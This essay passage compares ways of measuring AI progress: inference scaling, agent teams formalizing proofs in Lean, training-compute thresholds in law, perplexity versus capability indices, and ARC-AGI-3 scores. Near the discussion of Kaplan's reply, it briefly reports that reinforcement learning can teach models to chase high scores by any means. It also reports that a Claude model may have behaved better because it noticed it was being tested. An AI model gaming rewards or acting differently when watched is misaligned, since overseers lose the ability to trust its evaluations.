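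Repeated attempts can produce a very similar line. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that the chart alone gives little evidence that o1 did better than brute force, though he guesses that it did. One good reason to agree with his guess is that o1 had to commit to one answer, whereas the curves for repeated attempts count a problem as solved if any attempt is right.

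Companies train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to estimate how much of the improvement came from the training itself and how much from the longer reasoning it made possible. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier model that he assumed was its starting point. He estimated how well Sonnet 3.7 would do if it wrote only as many tokens as the earlier model, and counted its gain over that model as the effect of training. He attributed the rest of the improvement to reasoning at up to 30 times the length.

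| Test | Gain at equal length (percentage points) | Gain from longer reasoning (percentage points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (contest problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder contest problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, had used the same data to attribute about half the gain to training. They switched off Sonnet 3.7's reasoning before comparing it with the earlier model, but Ord notes that Sonnet 3.7 still wrote about twice as much. His correction is sensible, though it rests on one pair of models from one company.

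The percentages are easy to misread because the model learned during training to use the extra length well. The earlier model might have gained very little from writing 30 times as much. Ord's main concern is cost, since a company pays for training once but pays for longer reasoning every time someone asks a question. If most progress comes from longer reasoning, further progress could become too expensive. *Scaling inference*, an essay on LessWrong, puts the cost of running OpenAI's later model o3 at full effort at about $3,000 for a single visual puzzle, but adds that such costs were falling roughly tenfold a year.

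*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that models also use more computing because people give them bigger jobs. When a person does the work, a ten-hour job costs ten times as much as a one-hour job, and people don't consider that unsustainable. Redwood therefore proposes measuring a model's cost as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same task. If a new model does longer tasks at the same fraction, the improvement can be repeated without making AI more expensive than human labour.

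Redwood expects cost to rise in proportion to the length of the task until the model nears the limit of its ability. After that, returns get much worse, and even on work that is easy to check, a model might need eight times the computing to complete tasks twice as long. Redwood illustrates this with invented data and only suspects that most progress in 2025 was affordable, so its reply doesn't refute Ord's measurements. Redwood's way of looking at cost is still the better one, and the ten open mathematics problems that OpenAI's Astra solved for about $2,000 suggest that the cost can be very low even for hard work.

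### Where more attempts stop helping

By 2026 researchers could measure how much extra computing time helped on tasks lasting many hours. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 12 tasks that a program could score, such as speeding up code for graphics chips. They ran agents, which are copies of a model that can write and run programs, for 12 hours each. Most used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small Chinese model.

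Keeping the best result from 50 separate agents gave between 81% and 100% of the improvement that 100 agents gave. Some levelling off is to be expected. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten attempts is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2, so each tenfold increase in attempts adds less than the one before.

Longer sessions helped even less. On a task that required classifying items in a network, doubling an agent's time from six to 12 hours raised its average score from 52.0 to 52.7 out of 100. Having two agents work together for six hours each, which also took 12 agent-hours, raised the average score by 5.4 points.

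Wang and colleagues then organised 100 agents into ten teams of ten, whose members shared notes on a forum, and kept the best team's result. On the network task, a lone agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and a team averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The bell curve predicts these best scores:

100 lone agents: 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 ≈ 82

10 teams of ten: 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 ≈ 92

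The calculated advantage of teams over lone agents is 13%, and the measured advantage was 17%. The calculation is less reliable when scores don't follow a bell curve, and it predicted the wrong winner on three of the 12 tasks. The teams actually won on ten. The difference was largest on the task of translating a mathematical proof into Lean, where the best of 100 lone agents scored 19.0 and the best team scored 54.8. Both arrangements used the same model, the same number of agents and the same number of hours.

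Wang and colleagues found that a single team of 100 did worse than a single team of 64 on all four tasks where they tried it. It also did worse than ten teams of ten. They cite earlier work showing that large groups tend to settle on one approach and stop exploring others. A single team also has no second result to fall back on.

Sharing discoveries can make a problem solvable when separate attempts fail. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed all 64 attempts at LP85, an unfamiliar game from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Teams of five agents that shared their discoveries solved it in 65% of trials. Sixty-four straight failures would be unlikely if each attempt had more than about a 5% chance of success, and at 5%, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts would succeed is only 23%. The teams generated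 about twice as much text as separate agents did, but doubling the number of independent attempts to ten would raise that chance to only 40%.

A simple example shows how sharing can help so much. Suppose a problem has ten steps, and an agent gets one try at each, with a 50% chance of getting it right. An agent working alone has a 1 in 1,024 chance of completing all ten, so the chance that at least one of five separate agents does is about 0.5%. If the five can check each step and all continue from any version that works, each step succeeds 97% of the time, and all ten succeed 73% of the time.

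The benefit of more computing time depends on being able to recognise a correct step. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of computer tasks where the available feedback may not reliably rank partial solutions. Park and colleagues found that teams of two did no better on it than two separate attempts. Teams also did worse when they had little computing available, because coordination used some of it.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups

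Formal mathematics is unusually well suited to teams because a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which was 129 pages long, in 1995. Mathematicians expected that translating it into a form a computer could check would take years. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days in August 2026, proving about 29,500 intermediate theorems and writing 13 million lines of Lean.

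The work divides well because an agent can use a theorem before anyone has proved it. Once the agents agree on its exact statement, one can prove it while others work on what follows from it. But Claude's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, describes as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent could look up which statements still needed proofs and choose one.

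An agreed statement could still be false, and any work that relied on it would then be wasted. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, reports that other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. These checks caught several false statements early. Progress was hard to predict, even for the agents. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major component, and they finished it that evening.

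In November, Anthropic ran the project again with 1,000 agents and without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, by Martin and colleagues (2026), reports that this team finished in 28.7 hours, about a ninth of the time. The first run had used about six billion tokens and the second used a third as many:

6 billion tokens ÷ 11 days ≈ 6,300 tokens/s

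2 billion tokens ÷ 28.7 hours ≈ 19,400 tokens/s

Generating tokens three times as fast therefore explains only one factor of three, and needing fewer tokens explains the other. The second team had a newer model, a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas (smaller results) already proved in the first run, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding agents. The second team had more than ten times as many agents as the first but generated tokens only three times as fast, perhaps because many agents were waiting for Lean or for something useful to do. Amdahl's law applies here too, since steps that can't be divided among the agents limit the gain from a larger team.

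The second proof was also under two million lines long, a seventh of the length of the first, so the number of lines is a poor measure of how much mathematics a team has done.

The classification of finite simple groups has a much longer proof. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. Roughly 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof that the list of these groups is complete, and it fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents that translated the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

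The agents started from a plan of the whole proof. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, displays this plan as an interactive map. Like the Fermat team, the agents could follow an argument that people had already found, but the published argument wasn't always sound. Axiom lists 34 places where its proof had to depart noticeably from the published record, in addition to many minor errors. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which Axiom proves in a different way. Repairing a gap like that is harder to divide among agents than translating a sound argument, because nobody knows in advance which smaller statements the repair will need.

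## Training compute and prediction error as measures of a model

Lawmakers who want special rules for the most powerful AI models have to decide which models qualify, preferably before anyone uses them. Several governments have set a threshold based on training compute, the number of operations a computer performs to train a model, regardless of what the training achieves.

### The legal thresholds

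The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk, and the European Commission can decide that a model trained with fewer operations does.

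President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the US government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but two states have since written the same threshold into law, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) notes. Anthropic has drafted a national bill that would set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

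| Rule | Operations | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Anthropic's draft US bill | 10²⁵ | Circulating in Congress |

The best argument for these thresholds is that developers can work out the number before training starts. For each token of text, a standard language model performs about two operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers in its network) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion parameters, learned from 15 trillion tokens:

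6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

A regulator can check a training compute figure from the outside, because large training runs need large buildings full of chips. If 10,000 Nvidia H100s each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, they need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. A run of that size also costs a great deal of money, so the rules do not affect students and small companies.

Compute is also a good predictor of how well a model turns out, as long as the method of training stays the same. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and measured their pretraining loss. This is the average error in predicting the next piece of text, before any later training. It fell very regularly as compute, C, increased:

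loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore reduced the loss by about 11%. Kaplan and McCandlish later co-founded Anthropic, and both now argue that compute is a poor guide to what a model can do.

### Better methods with fewer operations

In a 2024 essay, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed compute threshold to work. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters. Training it on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly five times as many as Llama 3 8B required. Yet according to Hooker, the smaller model, released a year later, easily outperformed it.

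Training compute also leaves out gains made after training, such as from longer reasoning or access to a calculator and a search engine. Hooker prefers a threshold that moves as models change, combined with other measures of risk.

Effective compute, which Cotra used in her forecast, is meant to correct the count of operations by multiplying it by the gain from algorithmic progress since a reference date. That gain has to be measured, and the best-known measurements are from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and other institutions. They used published results from language models built between 2012 and 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months.

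Suppose one company trained a model in December 2024 with 10²⁶ operations, and another trained one in December 2026 with 5 × 10²⁵. Twenty-four months contain three halvings, so the later company gets eight times as much out of each operation:

5 × 10²⁵ × 2³ = 4 × 10²⁶

The later model took half as many operations to train as the earlier one, but it has four times the effective compute, measured as the number of operations its training would have taken with 2024 methods.

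By the same arithmetic, a fixed threshold becomes less effective over time. Biden signed the order in October 2023, and the required compute halved 4.5 times in the 36 months to October 2026. A model that would have needed 10²⁶ operations at the start of that period needed only 4.4 × 10²⁴ at the end, less than half the European threshold.

These results are much less exact than they look. Ho and colleagues' estimate of eight months has an uncertainty range of five to 14 months, so the 4.4 × 10²⁴ could be anywhere from 7 × 10²³ to 1.7 × 10²⁵. The gain may also depend on the size of the model. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the improvements from the same period in small models and found that they accounted for only a tiny part of the estimated gain. Most of the rest seemed to come from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage over older networks grows with the amount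 of compute. If so, the same discovery multiplies effective compute by different amounts for a small laboratory and a large one.

Effective compute also lacks the main advantage of counting operations, which is that the count can be calculated before training. Nobody can know how much a new method adds to effective compute until someone has trained a model with it and measured the result.

### Claude models below 10²⁶

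According to Willison (2025), Anthropic said in March 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't a 10²⁶-FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. Many people assumed that later Claude models had grown far past 10²⁶ FLOPs. On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs would burden small developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs, a hundred times the threshold.

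Four days later, McCandlish announced that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, some with considerably fewer. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish included models that had advanced the frontier, and attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the total covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, so the low figure is not explained by leaving out reinforcement learning.

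"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and McCandlish didn't list the models. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and guessed that Opus 5.5 did too. Even so, the announcement is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model needs anything like 10²⁷ to be among the leaders, as is the estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5.

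Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026. According to IT之家, McCandlish thinks the higher threshold misses some capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, outside the rules. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he thinks it trains its models more efficiently than others. If algorithmic progress halves the compute needed to reach a given level of performance every eight months, it would offset the tenfold reduction in only about 27 months.

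The announcement worried people who hope to control AI by monitoring large computer clusters. backslashN cites a proposal called Plan A, which assumed that developers could safely publish their algorithms because inspectors would watch every cluster big enough to use them. If 10²⁶ operations are enough for a leading model, many more clusters are big enough.

Developing a model takes more compute than a single training run, however. According to 机器之心, Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments and generating training data. A small group with a copy of Anthropic's methods might be able to train a Claude model, but it probably couldn't have discovered the methods. A company's total compute may therefore be a better guide to how quickly its models will improve than to how capable its latest one is.

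### Prediction and compression

If compute has to be corrected for algorithms by measuring loss, one could track the loss instead. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026). He wants AI companies to compare their models by perplexity, which is pretraining loss on another scale, and to base shared safety limits partly on it. He describes the core of modern AI as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data.

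The two are equivalent because good predictions make short codes. Suppose a sender and a receiver have identical copies of a language model. The sender takes the numbers from 0 to 1 and divides them among all the possible next words, giving each word a share equal to the probability the model assigns to it. The sender keeps only the share of the word that actually comes next, divides that share in the same way for the word after it, and carries on to the end of the text. If the model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the remaining interval has a width of

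1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64

It takes about log₂ 64 = 6 bits to specify a number inside that interval. The receiver runs the same model, makes the same divisions and reads off the words. A better model that had given each of the three words a probability of 1/2 would have left an interval of 1/8, and the message would have taken 3 bits. (Rounding can add a bit or two to the whole message, however long it is.)

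Conversely, a program that compresses a text to n bits in effect assigns it a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so a better compressor is also a better predictor. Shannon's reader, whose guesses could stand in for the text, was an early example of this link between prediction and compression.

Log-perplexity is the average of log(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed model. The last figure is roughly the level at which OpenAI's models began making notable mathematical advances. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased model from November has reached 0.732.

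If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4's typical probability for the right token was e^(−0.91), or 40%, and the model at 0.76 raised it to 47%. That sounds like a small change, but the differences multiply over a long passage. For 100 tokens, the newer model's probability for the correct text is

e^(100 × (0.91 − 0.76)) = e¹⁵ ≈ 3 million

times as high as GPT-4's.

Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts, regardless of its speed. Running GPT-4 on chips twice as fast would leave its log-perplexity at 0.91. Pachocki's proposal therefore departs from counting operations, because a model can improve its score only by predicting better. It remains to be shown how closely prediction tracks problem-solving.

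### What a lower loss means

According to 机器之心, Pachocki prefers loss to ordinary tests for several reasons. Loss summarizes a broad range of abilities in one number, and it keeps falling after models have reached full marks on a test. It might also give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for yet. A company can also measure it before starting reinforcement learning, which may bring its own risks.

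Prediction loss is hard to use as an early warning because nobody knows which abilities come with which loss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's reaction to OpenAI's chart, that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which height. An earlier comment, *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, made the same complaint about a standard test of text prediction. The loss figures alone don't explain why a model at 0.80 bits per character is useful when one at 0.90 is largely useless.

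Text isn't fully predictable, so the loss can't fall to zero, and nobody knows the lowest value it can reach. OpenAI reduced the loss by 0.029, from 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra to 0.732 for the unreleased model. If the floor is 0.70, that step removed nearly half of the error that could still be removed. If the floor is 0.50, it removed only 11%. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the challenges to his proposal.

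A model with a lower loss can still make more mistakes. For example, two models might answer the same yes-or-no questions. The first always gives the right answer a probability of 51%, so it is right every time, with a loss of 0.97 bits per question. The second gives the right answer 99% on nine questions out of ten and 40% on the tenth. It gets a tenth of the questions wrong, but its loss is only 0.15 bits per question because it gives the other right answers such a high probability. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves a related result for language models and warns against choosing between models by perplexity alone. The problem is worse for long mathematical arguments, because most of their tokens are routine and the average gives no extra weight to the few on which the proof depends.

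The text used to measure prediction error also matters. OpenAI tests its models on its own computer code, which it keeps out of the training data. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI does this because models trained on most of the internet have often seen the questions in public tests, or similar ones, and can score well from memory.

Testing on private code solves that problem, but a model that trains on more code could improve on the test without getting better at everything else. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures on OpenAI's chart, leaving out its unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Toby Ord suspected that the change might be an artifact,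 and one possible cause is that newer models train on more code. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase expresses doubt that the acceleration is an artifact, but notes that OpenAI has little test data and that it isn't clear whether the chart allows for a change in how the models split text into tokens. A model that uses longer tokens has fewer to predict, and each is harder, so averages per token aren't comparable until they are converted to a common unit.

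### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The most important drawback is that pretraining loss is blind to reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. (Anthropic has added tests of its own, so *Epoch AI* cautions that its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.) The figures in this table are those that 机器之心 reports:

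| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1, which learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length, scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 scores 12 points lower than o3, although it predicts text better. A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Pretraining loss fails Prentice's test for a good substitute because it reflects almost none of the difference that reinforcement learning makes.

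The two companies' losses can't be compared because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Claude's loss of 0.279 therefore doesn't mean it is three times as good a predictor as GPT-4o. Only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, and both get steeper in 2026.

Kaplan's examples come mostly from 2024 and early 2025, when reinforcement learning was new and improving quickly. Anthropic's more recent models make loss look much better:

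| Model (2026) | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The correlation between loss and score in these seven models is −0.95, and a straight line fitted to them gives about 5.6 more points for each 0.01 reduction in loss. But the line predicts a score of 155 for the three Sonnet models, which is 15 points too high for Claude 3.7 and 25 too high for Claude 3.5. Loss therefore works well for comparing models that one company trained in similar ways within a few months, but badly for models that had less or different reinforcement learning. Linpack had the same weakness as a guide to other kinds of computing. Some of the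 correlation also arises because the company was improving the later stages of training during those months.

Faisal reports Kaplan's summary that loss tends to put a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A company that starts with a good predictor can expect a certain minimum ability from it, but later training may raise the model far above that minimum. This is a reasonable reading of the figures, and it explains why a high loss is no assurance that a model's abilities are limited, even though a low loss is evidence of ability.

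### How much improvement a fixed loss allows

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how far models can improve when their pretraining loss stays the same. He used 19 reasoning models of eight billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Anyone can download and run these models, so he could measure all of them on the same texts, which were newer than the models' training data, and correct for differences in how they split text into tokens. He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the public Epoch index from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity.

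At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so

6.9 ÷ 13.3 ≈ 52%

The uncertainty range is 35% to 75%. If the result also holds for the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, freezing perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would presumably put more effort into everything else, so the other half of that progress might be faster than it was in his data.

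The formula, which combines perplexity with a date, accounts for 90% of the variance in the 19 models' scores. Perplexity alone would miss about half of each year's improvement. Ivanov also found that measuring perplexity on code, on web pages or on a mixture of other texts made little difference to the estimate. This weakens Ord's doubt about using code as test data, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's acceleration is real, because a company can favour code more than the open models' developers did.

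According to 机器之心, METR also found that improvement on the Epoch index accelerated far less in 2026 than the decline in OpenAI's loss did. Either the later reductions in loss bring smaller gains in ability than the earlier ones, or the index and the loss partly measure different things.

### Raising the loss on purpose

The second drawback Kaplan gives is that a company under a limit could easily make its model's loss look worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give an extreme example. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives that letter a probability of zero, so the first Z in the test text makes the perplexity infinite, even if the model is very capable in every other way.

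More subtly, the company could reserve half of the model's probability for a dummy token that it ignores when generating text. This would halve every real token's probability and add ln 2, or 0.69, to the log-perplexity. OpenAI's best figure would nearly double, but the model would give users the same answers.

Auditors would catch tricks this crude, but some changes that raise the loss have legitimate uses. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, or adjust the last phase of pretraining to suit the reinforcement learning that follows. Larsen and colleagues point out that it may then be unclear whether the company is cheating. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to bring out any ability the company has hidden.

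According to 机器之心, Kaplan mainly worries that a company loses almost nothing by making such changes, because customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. A company has more to lose by lowering its score on a capability index, because it would have to sell a worse product or lie about its tests, and auditors have a better chance of detecting a lie.

The third drawback concerns safety more than measurement. A limit on pretraining would encourage companies to take smaller base models and train them harder with reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase high scores by any means. Kaplan reported that among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less in automated tests. Misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He conceded that this evidence is preliminary, since Fable 5.2 was the most likely of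 the four to notice that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason.

### Where Pachocki and Kaplan agree

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than their exchange suggests. Larsen and colleagues quote Pachocki as proposing "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", not a limit based on loss alone. He lists progress outside pretraining among the proposal's weaknesses, and acknowledges that companies' figures are hard to compare and that a loss doesn't translate directly into a test of anything dangerous. Kaplan wants companies to keep publishing their losses and would use them as an early warning.

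Both also think that loss is a better guide to a model's ability than the number of operations used to train it. According to 机器之心, Kaplan says a company could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, even if nothing limited the speed of its research. Outsiders can still verify operations more easily than loss, which is a good reason for a law to keep counting them, but a regulator who relied on them alone would have missed most of this year's Claude models.

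Pachocki and Kaplan still disagree about which measure should come first. Pachocki would build the limits around perplexity. Kaplan would put more weight on a capability index measured after all training is finished, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, where the evaluators could run such tests on unreleased models.

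## Measures of the problems solved: time horizons and capability indices

The capability index that Kaplan prefers to pretraining loss is based on the problems a model solves, regardless of the resources used to train or run it. Computer scientists defined machine intelligence by its results long before any machine could take a broad range of tests. Their most general definitions are still too abstract to apply to a modern AI system, but several newer measures give each model a score, and forecasters now use those scores.

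### Goals achieved, in theory

In 2007 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is any program that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a maze, a coin-guessing game or chess against a particular opponent. Legg and Hutter add up the agent's success in all possible environments:

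intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) · V

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about a millionth, so simple environments dominate the score.

The formula does not count the computation an agent uses. The environment waits for each action, so an agent that takes a trillion years over every move scores as highly as one that makes the same moves immediately. The agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter calls AIXI, considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, so no computer can run it.

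K also depends on the programming language. In a language with a single command for "play chess", chess is a simple environment. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an AIXI designed around one language can score close to the minimum when a different language sets the weights. One response is to choose a plain language without special commands, as Legg and Joel Veness did in 2011 when they estimated the scores of several learning programs by running them in randomly generated environments. Their approach makes the formula usable for simple learners, but the score predicts little about harder tasks because they barely affect it. If the shortest program for chess with an opponent is 1,000 bits long, perfect play adds at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to the score.

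Yudkowsky proposed a different measure in 2008, which he called optimisation power. It requires ranking all possible outcomes by how well they meet the agent's goal, and finding the share that are at least as good as the actual one:

optimisation power = log₂ (1 / share)

An outcome in the best 1/1,024 of possible outcomes counts as 10 bits of optimisation power. A solved Rubik's cube is one of about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so solving it counts as about 65 bits. These bits have little to do with an information rate. Someone who only memorises a scrambled cube takes in about 65 bits in Shannon's sense, but exerts almost no optimisation power because the cube is still scrambled.

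Someone who takes a month to solve the cube has as much optimisation power as Tommy Cherry. Yudkowsky accounted for resources separately, by describing intelligence as optimisation power across many domains divided by the resources used. The main difficulty is counting the outcomes, since nobody can list every possible bridge. The measure also includes luck, so a winning ticket in a lottery with 16.8 million numbers scores 24 bits. Repeating the trial would expose the luck but wouldn't make the bridges easier to count. The measure therefore suits puzzles with a known set of outcomes, but a high score on one doesn't predict success on another.

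### Learning new skills from little experience

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in 2019 that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, his formula is

intelligence ≈ average of [difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

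Chollet's formula averages over a stated range of tasks. If two learners start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill, the one that needed less experience is more intelligent by this measure. LeCun counts the child's terabytes of data as an advantage over a language model, but they would lower the child's score in Chollet's formula.

Chollet left computation, time and energy out of the main formula, though he thought one could add them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs tests based on his ideas, now plots each model's score against its cost per task in its *Leaderboard*, which treats efficiency as part of intelligence.

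The newest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, but Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that it did so only with a special setup. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%.

The setups differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers the version released in September, explains that the standard setup lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses conversations that get too long. The September version did much better with the extra memory, at every level of reasoning effort:

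| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapted score | Adapted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

On the standard setup, runs that cost less in computing scored higher, so ranking them by cost would exactly reverse their order by score. A model that reasoned more about each move needed fewer moves, which saved more computing than the extra reasoning used.

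The journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objected that the near-perfect score came from the software around the model. OpenAI had made the case for that software in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level on the official setup. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning between moves. OpenAI has a good point, since a person playing the game doesn't forget their reasoning after every move. The adapted score better shows what a user can get from the model, while the standard score is fairer for comparing models from different companies.

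A model with a perfect score can probably work out other unfamiliar games of this kind. The September version was also efficient, using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize. But the foundation defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently, and a set of simple games covers very few of those skills. ARC Prize accepts this limit. It designs each new test to find what people can do that machines still can't, and expects to replace the test as models improve.

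### Time horizons

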